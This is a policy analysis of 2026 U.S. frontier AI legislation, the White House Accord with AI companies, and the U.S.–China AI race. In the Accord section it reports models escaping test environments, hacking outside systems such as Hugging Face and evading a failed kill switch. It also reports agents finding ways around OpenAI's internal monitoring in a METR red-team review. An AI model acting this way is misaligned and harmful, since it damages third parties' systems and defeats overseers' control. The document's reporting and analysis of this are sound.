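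The order's concern for start-ups also does not fit the frontier laws well, because a start-up rarely has $500 million in revenue or trains a model with 10^26 operations. California's AB 2013 is a better example of the problem. It requires model developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

For the largest developers, the cost of the reporting laws is probably too small to matter to the race. A company that employed 20 people at $300,000 each just to comply with state frontier laws would spend $6 million a year. For a developer spending $10 billion on AI over three years, that is less than 0.2 percent of its average annual AI spending. The money would buy some computing power, but not enough to change which country has the best model.

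Delay is more serious than cost because researchers measure the U.S. lead in months. But a developer can write its report while it finishes testing the model, and does not have to wait for the state to reply. The federal government has caused longer delays, of 13 days for GPT-5.6 and 18 days for Fable 5.

The argument that state laws slow AI developers is stronger as a prediction. If ten states each required an audit by their own approved auditor, a developer might have to give ten outside teams access to an unreleased model. That would take time and make leaks more likely, so it could weaken both the American lead and the security of the model's weights. One large state can also set a rule for the whole country, because few developers could afford to leave California. People in Ohio would then live under a rule they had no vote on. These are good reasons for a federal law, but they do not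 show that current state laws have slowed anyone.

The case for preemption also depends on what replaces the state laws. Trump ended Biden's reporting rule, and the pre-release review is voluntary. If Congress preempted SB 53 without passing a replacement, no American law would require a frontier developer to publish a safety plan or report a dangerous incident. Companies would then spend less on compliance, but a federal law with similar duties would also give them a single rulebook. The broader argument that any binding rule would cause the United States to lose its lead applies to federal rules as much as to state ones.

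Some supporters argue for a federal law without relying on the problem of patchwork state laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI risks cross state lines and that rules need support from both parties to survive a change of government. The second point matters to developers, who have seen one president create a reporting requirement and the next cancel it.

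### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 4 June, two days after Trump signed the order on pre-release review. Members circulate a discussion draft for comments before they introduce a bill. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Samp, Tobey and colleagues, lawyers at DLA Piper, describe a 269-page draft that includes reporting duties, mandatory outside audits, whistleblower protection and civil penalties.

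The draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would "federalize" the state frontier laws and set a revenue threshold of $500 million. The preemption extended well beyond laws on catastrophic risk. Trahan's office listed AB 2013 among the laws the draft would displace, along with part of SB 942, which makes large AI companies put watermarks in generated images, audio and video. The draft called for voluntary standards from NIST in place of the watermarking mandate.

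The breadth of the preemption drew opposition from both parties. On 16 June more than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They argued that a freeze would prevent them from acting while AI advanced quickly. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, calling preemption a "non-starter".

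In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. He objected that states would have lost power over many AI issues, while the federal government would have taken on only some of them.

### The FRONTIER Act

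In July the same two members introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's computing threshold and its figures of 50 people and $1 billion. It divides developers into three tiers, which the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

- Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report with each new or substantially changed model and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
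- Large developers would also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year, and report catastrophic risks from models that they use only internally. This tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years.
- Very large developers would also need continuous assessment by a private organisation that the government licenses. This tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

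A laboratory enters a higher tier only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending thresholds. One that spent $3 billion on a powerful model but sold nothing would have only the basic duties, even though its model might be as dangerous as a commercial one.

The annual auditor checks whether a large developer follows its own framework, while the licensed organisation has the harder job of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Applying it would take a lot of judgement, since nobody has a reliable way to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of a pandemic. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. The organisation could lose its licence for poor work, but people harmed by a model it approved could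 sue it only for wilful misconduct.

A new under secretary of commerce would write the detailed rules. That official could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so the law would miss more models as training methods improved. The threshold could also favour Chinese companies, because a Chinese company that is short of chips is more likely than an American one to stay below it. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with only about a seventeenth of the operations needed to reach the threshold, though later Chinese models may have used more.

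### Emergency orders under the bill

The commerce secretary could order a developer to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger was too close to allow it. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Each violation could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could carry up to ten years in prison.

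This would let the government stop a model, a power it does not clearly have today. Developers would not need a licence to release a model, and the government would have to justify stopping one. A provisional and a final order together could keep a model off the market for 135 days. That is about as long as the entire American lead in public models, so a mistaken order could be damaging. The courts could not review most objections to a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one.

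The bill offers developers more protection than did the letter that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The secretary would have to describe the danger, state what would end the restriction and send the order to Congress within three days. It would also be hard to argue that a bypass exposing minor flaws threatened 50 lives or $1 billion in property.

The bill would make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But the Fable letter was based on a different risk, use by foreign military intelligence. A future secretary could give the same reason and claim that the limit did not apply. To close this gap, Congress would have to state how the emergency power relates to export controls.

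### What the states would keep

The FRONTIER Act would preempt state rules on disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI, enforce general consumer and privacy laws, and decide what their own agencies buy. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and enforce the Act's reporting and audit duties in court.

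The Office of Rep. Trahan credits this change with winning over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had objected to the June draft's preemption. The change would probably also spare AB 2013, because the training data summary it requires need not concern catastrophic risk. The bill would thus preempt the laws that apply to a few rich companies but leave AB 2013 in place, which start-ups have more reason to complain about.

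The preemption clause bars a state law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on developers, and California could argue that duties already in force are not new. Trahan's office described SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets, but a court might give more weight to the text than to a sponsor's summary. The clause also has no delayed start, while large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. If the clause does cover SB 53, the California duty could end months before the federal one begins.

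The bill also lacks the June draft's whistleblower protections. SB 53's protections might survive, since they concern how a company treats its employees rather than what it discloses. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

The sponsors defended the bill as good for American leadership. Rep. Obernolte's office said it would prevent a patchwork of state laws and keep the country the global leader in AI. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, cited a model that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. "Innovation and guardrails are not opposites," she said in a statement released by Rep. Trahan's office, arguing that the country needs both to stay ahead of its adversaries. She used the leadership argument to support binding rules, whereas Trump's order treats regulation mainly as an obstacle.

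### The proposals compared

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate Senate draft from September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A duty of care is generally a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. It could require more than the FRONTIER Act's reports, because a company that had published everything might still have acted carelessly.

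| Proposal | Who is covered | Main duties | Enforcement | Effect on states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House legislative framework, March 2026 | AI in general | The December order asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard | None; a recommendation to Congress | Preempts conflicting laws, with exceptions such as child safety |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Frontier developers, with a $500 million revenue threshold | Reports, outside audits, whistleblower protection | Civil penalties | No state rules on model development for three years |
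| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Reports, safety frameworks, audits, continuous assessment for the largest | Attorney general and participating states; commerce secretary for emergency orders | Preempts rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no expiry date |
| Senate draft, September | AI companies | Duty of care | Federal power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |

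None of these is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and a second committee on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that, by 17 September, 11 other AI bills had cleared committee since the start of the summer but none had reached the House floor.

On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service.

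### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and to be the subject of hearings and subpoenas. Committee chairs can subpoena documents and testimony, so Democrats could investigate the secret review framework or the Fable letter without passing a law.

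H.R. 9925, like any other bill, will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and it would have to go through committee again. Axios reported in June that if Democrats won the House, the party's own AI framework would probably become the basis for federal legislation, and not necessarily Trahan's deal with Obernolte.

The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although AI did not seem to have decided many races. A bill would still normally need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

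Trump's signature is far from certain. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of imposing strict requirements on companies. But only Congress can give him the general preemption he asked for in December 2025, and Democrats now have little reason to grant it without binding federal duties in return. The FRONTIER Act contains a version of that trade. Without an agreement, the state laws stay in force unless a court blocks them, and a developer that is now subject only to California's law will also have to report to New York from January.

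## The September 2026 accord with AI companies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised to arrange their own outside audits. Congress was still debating whether to require such audits of frontier developers. Trump called the accord "morally binding". That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and reached outside systems.

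### The testing incidents

Developers measure a model's hacking ability by letting it attack practice systems. The tests are supposed to run in an environment sealed off from real systems. If the seal fails, a model instructed to break into computers can attack computers that belong to other people.

Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from such environments and then entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI's best-known incident was the hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Fortune noted that by early August OpenAI had described how several of its agents coordinated during the hack. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) links to an earlier report that OpenAI paused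 training of its most powerful models after one escaped containment and its kill switch failed.

On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacks began. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

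Some industry leaders, most prominently Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had responded to the incidents by calling for slower development. In the Accord, the companies promised checks but did not promise to slow development.

### Who signed

Trump published the document as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but its own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It has one page of text and one page of signatures.

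Reports that count seven signatories include Trump in the total. The other six each signed for one company. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was giving a speech at the company's developer conference that day. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also counts six companies.

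Two important developers, Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign the Accord. Microsoft has an agreement to let the Commerce Department test its models, and Amazon's Ergo was the best American open-weight model in Raschka's December comparison.

### The four layers

Each company that trains or deploys frontier models is to set up "four layers of controls and audits". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the text:

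1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developers want, both in training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether they work.
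4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

In a hacking test, for example, the first layer might be software that cuts the connection when a model contacts an outside address. The internal team could stage a fake escape to check that the software works, and the outside evaluator could try an escape route the team had not thought of. If the software failed, the board committee would hear about it from people other than the executives who wanted the model released. Such reporting might have helped at OpenAI, where warnings reportedly went no further than the executives.

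According to TechSpot, Trump said a board would be created to oversee the safety of AI tools. The only such body in the signed text is a committee of each company's own directors. The committee's independence depends on who controls the company. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who oppose him.

The outside auditor's role is also limited to assessing whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what those controls are intended to do, so a developer with a single weak control could pass if that control works as designed. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. TechSpot pointed out that they can apparently also choose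 their evaluators and keep the findings private.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she would profit from stricter requirements, but the problem is real. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but the law defines auditor independence, and a public board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. AI evaluators have no comparable supervisor.

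The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They could, for example, agree on how to seal a test environment, and do so faster than Congress could amend a statute. An agreement among competitors to delay releases would carry more antitrust risk, even if they all thought a delay would be safer.

The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they were committed to the steps either way. They named no date or event that would trigger legislation. The statement would still help sponsors of the bills requiring audits, because six companies have now said in writing that audits are critical to safety, and any of them would find it awkward to tell Congress that the same audits are too burdensome.

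### What "morally binding" can mean

Trump compared the Accord to "a constitution", but courts cannot enforce it because it is only morally binding. A company that breaks it may face public criticism and lose some customers. It might also fear government retaliation, because the promise was partly to a president whose administration buys AI and controls exports. There is no evidence that officials have threatened to use those powers to enforce the Accord.

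When deciding whether an agreement is a contract, American courts generally look for an exchange, an intention to be bound, and terms clear enough to show whether somebody broke them. The government gave the companies nothing in return in the reported text. The companies' promises to one another might count as an exchange, but by calling the Accord voluntary and morally binding, Trump made it hard to argue that the parties meant to create legal duties. The terms are also so vague that a judge would have no way to measure whether a company's controls were "robust".

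Consumer-protection law, by contrast, does not require a contract. The FTC can act against a company that misleads customers about something that affects their decisions, and states have similar laws. If a developer tells hospitals that independent experts check its safety controls, that statement has to be true. For a first offence, the FTC can usually only order the company to stop, with fines if it disobeys. When Trump named the agencies that would deal with wrongdoing, he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball noticed, not the FTC. He was talking about people who misuse AI, so the omission is weak evidence of whether the FTC would act against a signatory.

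Suppose that one of the six companies stops using its outside auditor in 2027. What the law can do depends on how the company goes about it:

| What the company does | Does it keep the Accord? | Possible legal consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the audits and announces it | No | Probably none, since nobody is misled |
| Ends the audits but keeps advertising them | No | A deception case by the FTC or a state |
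| Switches to an auditor that checks very little | Arguably yes | Probably none, if the company describes the checks accurately |
| Ends audits that a customer's contract requires | No | The customer can sue under its own contract |
| Ends audits that it promised in its California safety framework | No | A fine of up to $1 million under SB 53, unless it changes the framework first |

Consumer law punishes a company for lying about its auditor, but not for dropping the auditor. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep public statements about audits vague. The government could get a firmer commitment without a new statute by writing audit requirements into its purchase contracts, as it already does with its rules against "woke AI". A company that then dropped its auditor could lose the contract.

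The companies can also be liable for harm their models cause, whether or not they comply with the Accord. OpenAI faces a class action in San Francisco over the Hugging Face hack. According to Duball, the plaintiffs accuse it of breaking a California computer-crime law and argue that it is responsible even if the models acted on their own. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A large damages award would probably give companies a stronger reason to seal their test environments than the Accord can, but it would come only after someone had been harmed.

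### The order on the name

The executive order Trump signed the same day, The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), binds only federal agencies and covers only the terms they use. Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official correspondence, reports and websites. Trump had complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that he also asked Congress to write the new term into law.

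Statutory definitions are unchanged, so what an agency calls a model does not affect which rules apply to it. The Commerce Department's November announcement on remote access referred to "American Super Intelligence Technology", but the rule itself depends on chip performance and where the chips' users are located. State AI laws also apply as before.

Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but federal documents now also use the term for a chatbot that answers questions about passports. A reader who knows only the research meaning could think that the Accord concerns machines that do not exist yet, when it applies to models already on sale.

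### Why officials preferred cooperation

Trump's main argument, as he told reporters, was that frontier models are "very complex" and hard for an outsider to "get into." Government testers already evaluate unreleased models, so outsiders can evidently learn a good deal about them, even though the companies know their own models best. If the models were too complex for outsiders, the Accord's third layer would not work either.

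He also said the companies are "going to be policing each other," according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. At least one company has already done this. Amazon's researchers found a way around a safeguard in Anthropic's Fable 5, which led the Commerce Department to restrict the model in June. But Amazon tested a product that was already on sale, whereas the hacks of outside systems began inside companies' own test environments. Competitors have no access to those environments, and the Accord doesn't give them any.

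Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the meeting, gave a reason for Congress to hold back, saying that technological progress had made the proposals in an earlier House report on AI obsolete. Detailed technical requirements do age quickly, but Congress can leave those to an agency and pass duties that need not become outdated, such as hiring an independent auditor.

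Most of the language about national leadership came from the speeches. In the Accord, the signatories wrote of "a positive future for the American people and the world", while Trump promised that day not to "stifle" a technology he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. Basu thinks Trump increasingly sees American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. Even Amodei, who wants to slow frontier development, said the companies had to work together to "win safely". Huang said that trust and innovation did not conflict, because "safety is how trust is earned". By his argument, audits would help companies keep customers and market share, but only if customers can see the results, which the Accord does not ensure.

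Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) criticises the language of American leadership. It argues that once officials treat American primacy as a matter of national security, they can oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous. That fairly describes how Trump has argued against regulation, but his administration does not reject every slowdown. It has delayed American models when it feared their hacking ability.

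Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, wants legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that push developers to take risks. A company that spends three weeks on careful checks may lose sales to one that spends three days. All six companies would be better off if they all did the checks, but each can gain by rushing them while the others keep their word. The Accord could solve this problem only if the companies could see whether their rivals were complying, which published audits would let them do.

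Supporters and critics of the Accord disagree less than their headlines suggest. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the Accord a positive step in many ways but sees open questions. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that self-regulation will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Amodei and Zuckerberg, who signed the Accord, both described it as a start.

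### Outside assessors since the Accord

Two signatories have since announced more outside scrutiny. On 15 October Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited publication rights. In mid-November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

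Both arrangements fit the Accord's third layer and go further by letting the assessors publish. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners have legal authority and a bank cannot remove them, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company agreed to it. METR now assesses two of the leading developers, which should help it compare their practices, but because it depends on companies for access, it also has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

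The timing does not show that the Accord caused either arrangement. Outsiders were already examining OpenAI's controls. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published on 22 October, covers the system OpenAI was using to monitor its internal AI agents on 21 July, ten weeks before the signing. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses and found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the review began. OpenAI says it now monitors all of them. An auditor who checked only whether the existing monitors were "operating as intended" could have missed the unmonitored runs.

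## The argument that binding rules would cost the United States its lead

On 12 September 2026, seventeen days before he signed the Accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the AI industry to slow down. President Trump responded the next day that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). The argument behind this slogan is serious, and people who want binding rules accept parts of it.

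### The four premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. The United States leads China in AI, but not by much.
2. Losing the lead would gravely harm American security and prosperity.
3. Binding safety rules would slow American developers enough to endanger the lead.
4. China would not slow down in return.

Its holders conclude that the government should not impose such rules.

The first two premises have support in both parties. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes both, argues that talk of an arms race has led the country to sacrifice regulation at home. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’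 on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). Two days later Representative Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cast America as the superhero of the contest and China as the supervillain (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*, 2026).

The administration keeps its review voluntary mainly because of the third premise. When Trump signed the June order, the White House wrote that overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to Newsday (2026). The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) calls the race "America's to lose" and expects heavy-handed intervention in a fast-moving market to backfire. Amodei accepts much of the fourth premise but still wants binding rules.

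The argument also depends on a comparison that its proponents often leave out. Even if all four premises are true, a rule could be worth having if it prevented more harm than a smaller lead would cause. Trump addresses this by dismissing the danger. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he called the companies' warnings "a hoax" and said that robots would not take over the world. Someone who thinks the danger is small may find any loss of the lead unacceptable, but someone who thinks it is large has to weigh it against the danger of a smaller lead, and the four premises alone don't settle which is worse.

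### What a lead of a few months buys

The first premise is mostly right about models, since the best public Chinese models were three to eight months behind in 2026. Anthropic considers the democracies' lead in computing power substantial but describes Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" in model intelligence. Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips and much less capital than their American rivals, and try to compensate with more efficient methods.

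The best objection is that the United States has already lost the lead in some respects. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, notes that people downloaded Qwen, Alibaba's open model, three billion times in six months, and thinks this gives China great leverage in developing countries. But downloads are a poor measure of influence, because one programmer can download a model many times and a company that downloads it may never use it.

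The second premise is harder to assess. Bessent warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Amodei agreed that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He argued that Chinese projects would take risks with control of their models that American companies try to avoid, and that even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

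Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, thinks several steps are missing from this account. In *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he accepts that the United States has to keep up with China, but asks how a better model would lead to military domination. A country that wants drones needs minerals, factories, engineers and trained units as well as software. He argues that the important thing is a specific gap in ability that the other side can't counter, and such a gap may close with the next model release.

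The value of a few months' lead therefore depends on how quickly a country can use it, which makes the second premise much more convincing for hacking than for drones. An air force takes years to buy and field a new drone, so it could hardly build a fleet before a four-month lead in models was gone. A hacking unit can use a better model the day it arrives. In four months, it could break into networks that defenders would then need years to clean up, and it could leave hidden access for later use.

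Another reply to Bauschard, which would apply to almost every use of AI, is that a small lead could grow if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose the best American laboratory is four months ahead when its models triple the speed of its work. In the four months before a Chinese rival reaches the same point, the American laboratory makes a year's worth of progress at the old pace. After that, both move three times as fast. The rival is still four months behind, but the gap in ability has tripled. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that something like this was starting across the industry, and that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer.

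The example assumes that the rival gains nothing from the leader's work. A Chinese developer that can distil or steal the new American models would gain from the acceleration too. Research might also run short of chips before it reached triple speed. Bauschard also asks why the country that built such powerful AI should expect to stay in control of it.

A lead can also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that, if China's leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. This risk grows with the size of the lead, so it is lower now than it would be if the United States were further ahead.

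### What binding rules cost in time

No frontier developer appears to have published how much a binding safety rule has cost or delayed it. For ordinary AI products, the European Commission estimated in 2021 that its proposed AI Act would add about €9,000 to €14,500, or 5 to 9 percent, to the cost of supplying a high-risk system worth around €170,000, such as hiring software. That increase could hurt a small vendor. But much of the work is documentation and checking, and there is no reason to expect it to grow in proportion for a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

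The delay a rule causes matters more to the American lead than the money it costs, and different rules cause delay in different ways. The table starts from a four-month lead and assumes that progress is proportional to research effort and that China advances as fast as American laboratories would have without the rule.

| Rule | What happens to a four-month lead |
|---|---|
| Reports and published safety plans | Almost nothing, if staff write them while other work continues |
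| A 30-day hold before every release | It falls to three months in public models and stays there |
| Safety work that takes 5 percent of research effort | It lasts 80 months |
| Safety work that takes 25 percent of research effort | It lasts 16 months |
| A ban on going beyond a certain level of ability | It is gone four months after American developers reach the limit |

The 30-day hold delays a company's releases by a month, and the delay doesn't grow with each new model because researchers keep working while officials test. A rule that diverts part of the research effort causes a delay that grows over time. The third premise is therefore false for reporting rules such as California's, doubtful for short reviews and true for a cap on model capabilities.

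David Sacks, an administration adviser who opposed the May draft, also argued that cutting the review from 90 days to 30 let laboratories take part without delaying releases. If he is right, making the same voluntary review compulsory would not delay releases either, because it would take no longer.

The table's assumptions also favor the third premise in other ways. Companies already test their models, so a rule adds only the cost of what it requires beyond what they would have done anyway. For the six companies that promised outside audits in the Accord, a law requiring those audits should cost little extra as long as they keep their word. If competition tempted them to drop the audits, the law would cost them more, but it would also do the most good in that case.

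China's progress may also depend on America's. If American frontier models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to distil, and the lead would last longer than the table suggests.

Leavy raises a better objection about what a rule might exclude. Amodei wants models to pass tests before release and to have an owner who can withdraw them if something goes wrong. Developers of open-weight models cannot recall them, so such a rule would put the American developers out of business, rather than slow them by a few weeks, and leave the market to Qwen and Kimi. Congress could avoid this by requiring the tests but not the ability to recall a model. That would leave the danger of open models where it is now, so lawmakers would have to weigh that danger against the loss of market share.

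Sacks also objected to the motive behind Amodei's proposal, saying it looked like "regulatory capture", in which a leading company asks for rules its newer rivals can't afford. Anthropic would plausibly cope with heavy rules better than a start-up. Revenue and computing thresholds like those in the state laws address most of this objection.

Anthropic thinks access to advanced chips and the tools for making them, rather than rules, decides the size of the gap between the United States and China. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a Senate committee, called this access the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Anthropic has an interest in this view because it doesn't sell chips and competes with Chinese developers who want them. But the amounts involved support the view, since a tenfold difference in computing power matters far more than a safety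 team that takes 5 percent of a laboratory's effort.

### China's rules for its own models

Chinese developers work under rules, though the fourth premise can give the opposite impression, and China has a requirement that no American federal law imposes. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required anyone who offers the Chinese public an AI service that could influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, a Chinese company cannot launch a public chatbot at home until the regulator has accepted its filing.

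The tests are mostly about content. The measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that undermines state power or national unity. They also cover discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers have to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. The model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 percent of harmless ones. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

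These rules don't cover a model that a company uses only for research or doesn't offer to the public in China. A laboratory could train a very dangerous model and use it internally without registering it. A national safety framework written by Chinese officials discusses the loss of control over AI, but it is nonbinding guidance.

China's example counts against the third premise, because compulsory approval has not kept its developers from competing. They need approval before they can launch at home, and they have stayed close behind American companies despite having far less computing power. They might have been closer without the rules, though, and a test for forbidden political content may be easier to pass than a test for hacking ability.

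It is weaker evidence against the fourth premise. China's government will clearly hold back a product to protect something it cares about, and it has cared most about political control. That does not mean it would delay Moonshot's next model because American officials had delayed one of OpenAI's.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China discussed a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). Bessent said Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. By his account, the lead gives America bargaining power, so losing it would also make an agreement less likely.

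Before Xi Jinping came to Washington in September, economic officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The presidents then agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a communication channel for incidents. The two official texts, shown side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". Both governments planned another exchange for November.

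A channel for incidents is useful if, for example, an American model escapes from a test and attacks a Chinese hospital, because officials in Beijing could otherwise think the attack was deliberate. But neither government promised in the published terms to test its models, limit them or slow their development. Xi said the technology must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

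China's government had rejected the plan in Amodei's essay two weeks earlier, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Amodei had asked for talks with China and also for Washington to stop selling it powerful chips and the machines that make them. To Beijing, this looks like a request to slow down while the other side cuts off supplies. Amodei has a reason for making both requests, since chip controls would protect the American lead if the talks failed, but combining them makes the offer hard for China to accept.

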